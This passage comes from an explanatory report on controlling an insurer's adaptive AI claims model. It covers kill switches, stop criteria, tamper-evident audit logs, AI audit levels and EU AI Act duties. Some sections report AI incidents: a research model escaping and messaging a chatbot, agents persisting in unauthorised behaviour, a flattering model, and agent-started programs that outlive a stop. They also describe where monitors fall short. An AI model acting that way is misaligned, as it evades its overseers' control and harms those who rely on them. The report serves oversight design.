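4. The software refuses all further requests from that job. It can take up to 35 seconds to do so because it stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests.

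This design does not depend on the research code to carry out the stop, which is useful because researchers change that code often. If Control Room itself fails, the software rejects every request. The insurer could build its mailing system the same way, so that it checks a central register before sending each refusal letter and sends nothing if the register does not respond. However, a fault in the register would hold up every letter, including the correct ones.

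The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. In September, the decision and the manual shutdown took two and a half hours, about 250 times as long. If the monitor itself had been able to order the stop through Control Room, the run could have ended about 16 minutes after the model got out. If the monitor had only alerted a person, and the person had hesitated as before, the new switch would have made little difference.

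Control Room also stops only the model's output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. A program that an agent has already started could therefore continue. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped a job.

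### Stops before a wide release

OpenAI stopped two other systems while only its own staff could use them. One was a model for very long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended access after the model failed in limited internal use in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. The user can then examine the session and let the model continue if the alarm was false, so the decision is made by someone who wants the task finished. The insurer's rule is stricter, because two senior managers have to agree before the claims model can keep running after a breach.

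The other was GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI put off on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence had also contributed to the July incident, in which agents rarely gave up on tasks that appeared impossible. A performance indicator such as the share of tasks completed could therefore have improved while the risk grew. This time OpenAI held the release back, whereas in April 2025 it had gone ahead with a release because of good scores. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

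The decision is hard for outsiders to assess. Jain's statement gives no figure for the bar, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI had written the criterion down beforehand. The company was also under pressure, because its training was paused and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Since customers never used GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody can observe any harm the delay may have prevented.

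### Where the time went

Companies also have incidents with agents in everyday work. In March 2026, an internal AI agent at Meta exposed data for two hours. Those two hours include the time it took to notice the exposure, decide to act and end it. An organisation needs to record these three times separately, because a better monitor shortens only the first. The table separates them as far as possible for the larger cases.

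| Case | First warning | Limit or rule in force | From warning to stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Emails that nobody had to read | $2 million limit without an automatic stop | About 2¼ hours | Over $460 million |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Testers' doubts before launch | No launch test for flattery | More than 3 days, counting only from release | Not measurable in money |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | A team's observation in late May | Judgement of on-call staff | About 8 weeks | Private data and credentials |
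| Research model, 20 September 2026 | Monitor's alert within 15 minutes | Automatic stop, which failed | About 2½ hours | 19 messages to a chatbot, then an 11-day pause |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Concerns of OpenAI's researchers | A "bar" without a published figure | Stopped before release | A delayed release |

In the four cases where the stop came late, a warning came before most of the harm occurred. Staff then lost time by not reading the warning, giving more weight to better news, judging the warning harmless or waiting for software to act. The nurses at Michigan instead received too many sepsis alerts. More alarms would have helped Knight only if someone had the job of reading them and the authority to disconnect SMARS.

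Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. Anyone who works backwards from a disaster is likely to find an early sign, but the similar signs that staff rightly ignored seldom appear in reports. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge the alert without knowing what would happen two weeks later.

The insurer can collect the missing half of this evidence itself. It should log every alarm that staff dismiss, with the reason and the name of the person who decided, and have someone else re-examine a random sample each quarter. If all 20 dismissals re-examined in the first quarter were correct, the share of wrong dismissals could still be as high as 14 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). If all 80 re-examined over a year were correct, that upper limit would fall below 4 per cent.

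## Audit trails and audits: what is recorded and what examiners find

The insurer can re-examine a dismissed alarm only if its audit trail records what the person who dismissed the alarm knew at the time. The trail must also record what the model did and which limits applied that day. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that organisations often scatter these facts across test software, configuration files and emails. After a complaint, investigators then struggle to establish even which version of the system was running.

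### The record of one refusal

To reconstruct a refusal from the week its supplier updated the model, the insurer would need a record like this one.

| What to record | Record for one claim |
|---|---|
| Claim and time | Claim 48213, Friday 6 March, 10:42 |
| System version | Supplier's model 7.2, installed on Wednesday, with the agent's memory as of Thursday night |
| Configuration | Instructions version 31, policy terms of January, permission to recommend refusals switched on |
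| Inputs | Claim form and two photographs. Repair estimate missing |
| Tools used | Search of the policy terms, search of the customer's earlier claims |
| Output | Refuse. Stated reason: no proof of the cost of the damage |
| Handler's decision | Handler 17 confirms at 10:58, after 50 seconds with the file |
| Indicators and thresholds in force | 6 wrong in a sample of 100, and 14 of 20 planted errors caught. With 6 to 9 wrong, handlers must catch at least 18 |
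| Alarm and who received it | Stop criterion met at 14:00. Head of claims alerted at 14:00, replies at 14:06 |
| Decision and reason | Head of claims stops the model recommending refusals at 14:21, because refusals for missing paperwork have risen since Wednesday |
| Effect | Mailing system holds the letter at 14:00. On Monday, handler 4 asks the customer for the estimate instead |

The log stores this record as several entries joined by the claim number, because the software writes a new entry for each event and never edits an old one. The thresholds belong in the record because the insurer may change them later, and an examiner needs to know which limit applied on 6 March. The 50-second confirmation time is also useful, because if most confirmations take less than a minute, handlers are probably not reading the files.

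Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording human decisions as carefully as technical events. They distinguish approvals, waivers of a normal control, and formal statements, such as a statement that a test was complete. If the chief operating officer and chief risk officer keep the claims model running after a breach, their decision is a waiver, and its log entry should give their names, their reason and when the waiver expires. Software can use these entries to enforce a rule, for example by blocking a new version until the log contains an approval for it.

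Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete record shows only the order of events, not whether one caused another. The model's stated reason may not be what led to the refusal. To test whether the missing estimate mattered, the insurer has to rerun the same model version on the same claim with an estimate added.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small working audit trail program and illustrated its use with two invented cases, a bank's mortgage chatbot and a hospital's note-writing assistant. This shows that an organisation can add an audit trail to common software with little effort. A study of real investigations would be needed to show whether the trail helps investigators reach better conclusions.

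### How a hash chain reveals changes to a log

An ordinary log is weak evidence because anyone with the right password can edit it. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. If one character of the data changes, the code changes completely, and there is no known practical way to construct a different text with the same code. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

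hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

H is the hash function, and the first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of an earlier hash. Here are three entries with invented, shortened hashes:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sample result: 11 of 100 wrong | start | a41c |
| 2 | Alert sent to head of claims | a41c | 7e09 |
| 3 | Head of claims dismisses the alert | 7e09 | c3d8 |

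Suppose the head of claims later changes the 11 to a 9, which is below the stop criterion's limit of 10. The first entry then produces a different hash, say 52bf, but the second entry still contains a41c. An auditor's program that recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

Someone who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating every later hash. The insurer should therefore send the newest hash to an outsider every day, such as its external auditor or a timestamping service. If someone then rewrites last week's entries, the chain will no longer match the outsider's copy. The copy also exposes deletions from the end of the log, which can't be detected from the remaining chain alone. A daily copy still leaves up to a day's entries open to tampering. The insurer doesn't need a public blockchain for this. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes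 a signed log inside the organisation, with an occasional copy to an outside service if appropriate.

Hashing takes very little computing time. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) measured tens of microseconds per event. If the claims model's agent takes 20 actions for each of 5,000 claims a week, hashing those 100,000 events at 50 microseconds each takes five seconds. Nakrani's program also detected every change in 2,000 random trials that altered, reordered, inserted or deleted events in a sealed log. The mathematics of the chain already implies this result, so the trials mainly confirm that the program works as intended.

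A hash chain protects only the entries it contains. It doesn't show whether an entry is true, and an event that nobody logged leaves no gap. A crash can also lose an entry after the system has acted. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) examines how to make the record of each decision durable enough to recover after a failure. The insurer could have its mailing system release a refusal letter only after the log confirms that it has stored the decision, but letters would then wait whenever the log is down.

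If the insurer and its supplier both sign every message between their systems, neither can later deny what it sent, which helps when they disagree. *AUDITA* (2026) describes an earlier system, PeerReview, in which computers sign all their messages and other computers check the logs. This ties each detected fault to the computer responsible and lets a computer that worked correctly disprove a false accusation. However, PeerReview deals with departures from a fixed protocol, and it is much less clear whether a refusal was reasonable.

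### Why an adaptive system needs stored versions

A log entry that names "model 7.2" is of little use if nobody can still run that model. If the insurer retrains the claims model every night, it produces 365 versions a year, and a customer may complain about a refusal from version 40 when version 130 is running. At 10 gigabytes each, a year's versions take up about 3.7 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. The insurer also has to keep the instructions, agent memory, tools and policy terms that went with each version. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* calls for strict versioning of datasets and models to avoid ambiguity when systems evolve.

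Even a stored version may not repeat its decision, since many models choose partly at random. *AUDITA* mentions an earlier system, CSAR, that logs the random choices along with the inputs so that the decision can be reproduced. If the random choices can't be logged, the insurer can run the claim through the stored version 20 times. If 19 runs end in refusal, the refusal was typical of that version. If only two do, the customer was unlucky, and the insurer should worry about how much its decisions depend on chance.

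An insurer that rents its model usually can't keep a copy, but it can save the complete outputs and run its fixed set of old claims through the model every night, not only before an update. That can reveal a change the supplier makes without a new version number, as Anthropic did twice in the spring of 2026.

### Privacy and the cost of a full record

Claim files contain medical reports, bank details and photographs of people's homes, and somebody could steal or misuse any extra copy. Storage is seldom the main obstacle to keeping copies. If a file with photographs takes up 10 megabytes, the insurer's 260,000 claims a year need 2.6 terabytes.

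Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting only hashes and redacted summaries in the shared log and keeping the full documents in a separate store with stricter access. An auditor can then check that a document has not changed without every user of the log being able to read it. This also reduces the conflict between a log that nobody may edit and a customer's right to have data deleted, because the insurer can delete the document and leave its hash in the chain. Before hashing anything short, such as a policy number, the insurer must add a secret random value to it. Otherwise anyone could hash all possible policy numbers and find the match.

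Handlers also have an interest in privacy. A signed record of every decision shows who confirmed a bad refusal, but a manager can also use it to pressure the handler who overrules the AI most often. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* warns of such coercion and allows people to sign under a pseudonym. At the insurer, the log could show "handler 17" while internal audit keeps the list of names.

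The largest expense may be staff time. If handlers spend two minutes writing a reason for each of 500 decisions a week on recommended refusals, that takes 17 hours and costs about €670. They should give reasons for confirmations as well as overrulings, so that overruling takes no more effort than confirming. The insurer can save money by keeping full records for refusals and only a summary for small payments. The law partly determines how long it must keep these records.

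### Auditing the model, its controls and the organisation

To audit the claims model, auditors might run 1,000 old claims with settled verdicts through it and count the errors. To audit its controls, they would check whether the planted errors resemble real ones, whether the alarm went off when it should have, and whether staff stopped the model within 90 minutes. To audit the organisation, they would examine who sets the limits, whether managers earn bonuses for refused claims, and whether bad news reaches the board.

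A good result in one of these audits is little evidence of how the others would turn out. Knight Capital's $2 million limit was not connected to automatic controls that would have blocked orders, although it looked sound on its own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole system or company from an examination of one part. It argues that auditors of advanced AI developers should examine the whole organisation, including systems that only its own staff use. OpenAI's incidents in 2026 support this, since they involved models in tests or training that no customer could have audited.

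Internal auditors know the business, can return every month and are easier to trust with confidential files, but they depend on the company for their careers. Independent auditors have less to fear from a chief executive, but the company they examine usually chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before they move between a developer and an audit firm. For their two highest levels of audit, they want someone other than the audited company to pay.

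An audit of an adaptive system goes out of date as the system changes. If the insurer retrains the model nightly, an annual audit examines one version out of 365. According to Brundage and colleagues, a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, the auditor's certificate for the claims model could lapse when the refusal rate leaves the 9 to 11 per cent range or when the supplier installs a new model. Findings about the organisation, such as who may overrule a stop, usually stay valid longer.

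### What access lets an auditor conclude

An auditor who can only send test claims to the model can report how it answered them, but not whether the insurer withheld a worse test result or sent letters without a handler's decision. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit report can see what the auditor was able to check. Each level adds to the access given at the one before.

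| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, some internal information, the company's own statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs, incident and decision records, staff interviews | Careless practice, selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
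| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, any process and all relevant staff, extensive continuous monitoring | Most concealment, undisclosed major training | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Secured logs across all hardware and software, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

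Auditors should word their conclusions to match the level of the audit. At level 1, they might write that in three weeks they found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they could write that they repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. They would also check that the model they examined is the one customers use, for example by comparing its statistical "signature" with that of the live system, much as the insurer reruns old claims every night.

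In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended level 1 for all developers of advanced AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and UL Solutions, and would benefit from greater demand for audits, but this does not affect the argument that an audit's conclusions can be no stronger than the access behind them.

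Deeper access can make audits more useful. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside testers from METR and Redwood Research with such access found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and that OpenAI then widened its coverage.

The insurer can apply the same scale to its own auditor. An auditor who has only test claims can estimate how often the model is wrong on those claims. With the audit trail and interviews, the auditor can report whether staff obeyed the stop criterion in the cases examined. The auditor would need continuous access to the model, the log and the mailing system to state that no refusal letter went out all year without a handler's decision.

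### Scores for AI developers' safety policies

Outsiders without access can still examine what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by SaferAI researchers, scored the published safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria, each from 0 per cent (not mentioned) to 100 per cent (the highest standard). One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two others reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

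Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best policy among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The low scores partly reflect the benchmark, which comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have had decades to develop their methods.

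The developers did especially badly on numerical thresholds and on several of the controls that would make a threshold effective.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Numerical KRI thresholds | 8 of 12 companies scored 10% or less |
| Numerical KCI thresholds for safeguards against misuse | No company scored above 10% |
| Numerical KCI thresholds for security against theft | Google DeepMind scored 50%, and only one other company scored above 0% |
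| Evidence that the paired thresholds keep risk within the tolerance | Google DeepMind scored 50%, and half of the companies scored 10% or less |
| Commitment to halt development if safeguards fall short | Four companies scored 50%, and the other eight 25% or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft scored 50%, and seven companies scored 0% |
| External audit | G42 scored 90%, Anthropic 75% and OpenAI 50%. The others scored 25% or less |

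Most policies used phrases like "meaningful uplift" for their risk thresholds without defining how much help to an attacker counts as meaningful. OpenAI did define a threshold for one risk, AI that speeds up its own development. The threshold was a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company set a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get around them succeed. The insurer's rule that handlers must catch 18 of 20 planted errors is such a limit, but the insurer has an easier task because wrongful refusals are frequent enough to count.

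The study's scores for halting are its closest measure of how many companies have a stop criterion. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the highest score, but the wording of each commitment allowed the company not to halt. For example, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, and Meta's commitment applied only if its model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. For escalation procedures, NVIDIA scored 75 per cent after promising regular safety drills, though the promise does not show that it has held any. Five companies scored 10 per cent or less.

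Some policies became vaguer between versions. One version of Google DeepMind's policy gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, and the next dropped the figure. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. In February 2026, after the scoring had ended, Anthropic removed its promise to pause regardless of what competitors do, so its score for halting no longer describes its policy. Unlike the other two, it published extensive reasons. Companies may revise a threshold for good reasons, but outsiders can judge the change only if the company keeps the old version and explains the new one.

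The study has two main weaknesses. SaferAI scored the companies against a framework it had largely written itself, and it had helped to write the policy of G42, which came third. It disclosed its work for G42 and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check them. The choice of criteria affects the ranking. SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20.

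The other weakness is that a company's practice may be better or worse than its written commitments. It may have strong controls that it does not publish, or it may break its word, as xAI did when it released its Grok 4 model without the promised report on test results. The scores measure how well outsiders could hold a company to its published policy, not how safely it worked. They also predate the changes that OpenAI made after the Hugging Face incident.

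### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of some automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that uses one to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the audit on its website. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to make companies commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

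The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing a group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. New York City's law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers to act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

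#### What researchers found in 116 audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. The city keeps no central list, so they spent hundreds of hours searching, and they found 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies had posted an audit, although nearly all of them use software to track applicants. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tool. *Null Compliance* is named after the resulting uncertainty.

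At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. *Null Compliance* had earlier found that 96 per cent of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible, because the remaining 4 per cent is about 15 low ratios, enough for each of the 13 reports in that sample to contain one. Employers and critics could each quote the figure that suits them, so readers need to know whether a percentage refers to ratios or audits.

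Missing data makes many of the ratios unreliable. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left these people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference they could make. If s of a known members of a group advanced, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between:

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

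If 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, the impact ratio for women is 0.9. Now suppose another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45 / 140 = 0.32 and the ratio 0.64. If all 40 were women and all advanced, the ratio would be 1.21. Under assumptions this extreme, 70 per cent of the ratios in the audits could have been below 0.8. The share falls to 28 per cent if the missing applicants are assumed to resemble the known ones in sex and race. Because the results depend so heavily on these assumptions, some of the audits can establish little.

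The choice of data was another problem. Seventy-five per cent of the reports used records of real applicants, 16 per cent used test data, and the source was unclear in the rest. One audit generated its applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores favour no group, so such an audit will tend to give a good result however biased the tool is. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions.

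For tools that give scores, the law's test is based on the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth could exclude most of one group even if half of every group scores above the median. The insurer would make a similar mistake if it compared the average refusal rates for two groups of customers but ignored large claims, where a refusal does the most harm.

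Some employers also posted the new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, which erased the earlier result. Gerchick and colleagues had to make their own archive copies. They could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they often could not tell whether a change in the results came from the tool or from the applicants.

#### What the State Comptroller found

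In a December 2025 audit report, New York's State Comptroller called enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases, to which the employers had not yet had a chance to respond. If all 17 are genuine, the department caught at most 6 per cent of them, far below the 90 per cent the insurer expects of its handlers.

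The Comptroller's staff also called the city's complaint line. Operators sent 75 per cent of the test calls about hiring tools to the wrong place, and none of these reached the department. The department relied on complaints to find violations, so it could learn very little from a low number of complaints. It had also neither used its own workbook for such reviews nor consulted the city's technology office.

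The insurer's own controls include both kinds of test. Re-examining the same files is a blind recheck, and a test call is a planted case. Both tested what officials did, whereas reading the department's procedures would have shown only what they were supposed to do.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), by November 2026 the department had more money, staff and technical expertise, and algorithmic decisions were among its early priorities under a new commissioner. Employers who violate the hiring law risk fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

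### Whether audits only check paper

Critics say that audits reward good paperwork, and evidence from New York gives them considerable support. An employer could comply with the law using invented data, and one auditor passed tools even when the sex or race of most applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool. Audits of AI developers can be equally narrow. Anthropic's policy promised an outside review about once a year of whether the company had followed its procedures, but not of whether those procedures reduced the risk.

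Defenders reply that audits force companies to create records that others can examine. The New York studies also support this. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate the effect of missing data only because the law made auditors state how many applicants they had left out. Because the audits that the department had reviewed still existed, the Comptroller could show that the department's reviews were poor.

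Such records can also have consequences that the original law did not provide for. In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to state expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even without intent. National Law Review warns that employers take a legal risk if they keep using a tool despite data showing such an effect. This risk gives employers a reason to correct a biased tool, but also a reason to decide that the audit requirement does not cover it. A duty to audit therefore works better if someone other than the company decides which systems it covers and rechecks a sample of the results.

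The insurer's auditor can check the log for missing entries by picking 60 refusal letters from the mailing company's records and looking for the entries behind each one. This takes 15 hours at 15 minutes a letter. A sample drawn from the log would not reveal letters that nobody had logged. If all 60 letters have a complete record, the share of refusals without one could still be as high as 4.9 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or about 1,270 of the year's 26,000. The auditor should then run the insurer's stop test without warning, instead of relying on the insurer's own results.

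## Regulation: the records and procedures that authorities require

The insurer chose its own stop criterion, log and audits. Authorities require some organisations to have parts of these controls, and the rules differ greatly in legal force.

| Rules | Whom they cover | Legal force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Most duties bind from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
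| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most advanced models | Binding since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Voluntary way to show compliance with the duties in the row above |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Due to bind from 1 January 2027 |
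| US guidance on model risk, SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Guidance only |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | Investment firms | Binding since January 2018 |
| US change control plans for medical devices | Device makers that apply for one | Optional, but the maker must follow an approved plan |

### When the AI Act treats a system as high-risk

Most of the AI Act's requirements for AI systems apply only to those it classifies as high-risk. According to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), a system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one (Annex I of the Act), or because its use is listed in Annex III. A system with a listed use is not classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

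For insurance, Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies. It does not mention home or motor claims, so the claims model is probably not high-risk, even if it wrongly refuses many customers.

That could change if the insurer extended the system slightly, for example by feeding the claims model's output into a tool that prices health policies. The combination could be high-risk even though a handler confirms every refusal. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which would not be binding even in their final form, make a system's intended purpose decisive in whether it is high-risk. Mondaq's *Commission Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-risk AI Systems* (2026) adds that human involvement does not remove high-risk status and that the Commission would assess linked systems as a whole.

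If the insurer did this with a system it had built itself on a rented language model, it would have the duties of both provider and deployer, because a company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name counts as a provider.

### What a high-risk system's provider and deployer must show

The table matches the main duties with evidence that the insurer already collects or could collect.

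| Article | Who | Duty | Evidence at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | The audit trail for each claim |
| 14 | Provider | People can override the system and halt it in a safe state | Stop tests timed until the last letter |
| 15 | Provider | A system that keeps learning limits the effect of biased outputs on its later inputs | A list of the decisions used for retraining, with blind rechecks |
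| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk, and keep logs for at least six months | Records of alarms, stops and dismissals |
| 43(4) | Provider | Reassess the system after a substantial modification, unless the change to a learning system was planned at the first assessment | A dated plan of permitted changes |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance after launch | The weekly indicators and a written monitoring plan |
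| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents | A report stating when staff learned of the incident |

The Act lets the provider set the limits. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined beforehand and appropriate to the system's purpose. Limits of 5 and 20 wrong recommendations per 100 refusals could both satisfy this, so the insurer would need to justify its choice by showing how it calculated the limit from the board's risk tolerance.

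Article 12 is similarly broad. It requires a log that helps people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after launch and supervise its operation. It does not require a hash chain, and for most systems it does not expressly require a record of the human decision. A log could therefore satisfy Article 12 without showing that a handler confirmed a refusal after 50 seconds.

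Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias. The experiments with professionals suggest that awareness alone does little to prevent it. The share of planted errors that handlers catch would therefore be better evidence that oversight works than a training certificate.

An insurer that retrains its model every night on handlers' decisions risks the feedback loops described in Article 15. After the faulty supplier update, about 11 wrong refusals a week got past the handlers. Each would enter the training data as a correct refusal and train the model to make more wrong refusals. The insurer could reduce this risk by training only on decisions that are outside the weekly sample and that a second person has checked without seeing the first verdict.

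*Article 26*, as published online by the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that normal use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

The article gives no number for when suspension becomes necessary, so a written stop criterion is valuable. But meeting the insurer's criterion does not settle the legal question, because chance alone triggers it about once every 37 weeks, and a false alarm does not necessarily indicate a risk of the kind the Act covers. The insurer should therefore write down separately which stops it will report and who decides.

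Under an exception, financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law. They keep the AI system's logs with the records those rules require. The exception mentions only monitoring, so an insurer may still have to suspend a dangerous system.

### Which dates moved

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and is now 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I.

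The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 14, 15 and 26. Articles 43, 72 and 73 are elsewhere in the Act and kept its general start date of 2 August 2026. The duties to monitor systems after launch and report serious incidents therefore already apply formally.

These rules probably have little practical effect yet, because they concern high-risk systems and Article 6, which defines that category, has been postponed. The amended Article 111 supports this reading, because it applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly on or after the new date. No court has confirmed this, so a provider that has a serious incident before December 2027 should ask its national authority what to do.

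The exemption for older systems is particularly important for adaptive AI. If the insurer launches its pricing system in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, the high-risk duties may never apply to it. If the design changes significantly, all of them apply, including a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The regulation does not specify whether nightly retraining changes a system's design. Replacing the underlying language model seems more likely to count as a significant change, although that may depend on what else changes with it.

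The rule could discourage improvements, since an insurer might keep a mediocre model to avoid the new duties. The insurer also has a reason to record every version from the first day, because it may later have to show which changes came before the deadline and how large they were. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. That leaves three months before the duties for Annex III systems start, which is too little time to build a monitoring system and collect a year of comparison data. The insurer's weekly samples would leave it much better prepared than a company that waits for the template.

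### Reporting a serious incident

A serious incident under the AI Act is a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A pricing model that charged people more because of their ethnic origin could qualify, because it could breach anti-discrimination law, but one wrongly refused claim for a phone would not.

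*Article 73*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, generally requires providers to report an incident within 15 days after they or, where applicable, the deployer become aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means unlawful conduct that harms people in several EU countries. Within these limits, providers must report as soon as they establish a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

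The reporting deadline can run from the day the deployer learns of a serious incident, so a slow claims department can leave the provider less time to investigate. If the head of claims takes nine days to pass on an incident, the provider may have only six left. Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider immediately, so the insurer's escalation ladder should include the provider's emergency contact.

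Article 73 also requires the provider, while it investigates, to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is difficult when the system alters itself every night, so the insurer would have to stop the learning as well as the recommendations, and copy the model, its memory and its logs before any repair. Repairs can easily destroy useful evidence, as when OpenAI's repair in July 2026 erased its agents' message board.

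In September 2025, the European Commission issued draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, 2025). It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted one, so companies should treat the draft as provisional.

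### Duties for general-purpose models

Other duties apply to the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure it against theft, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

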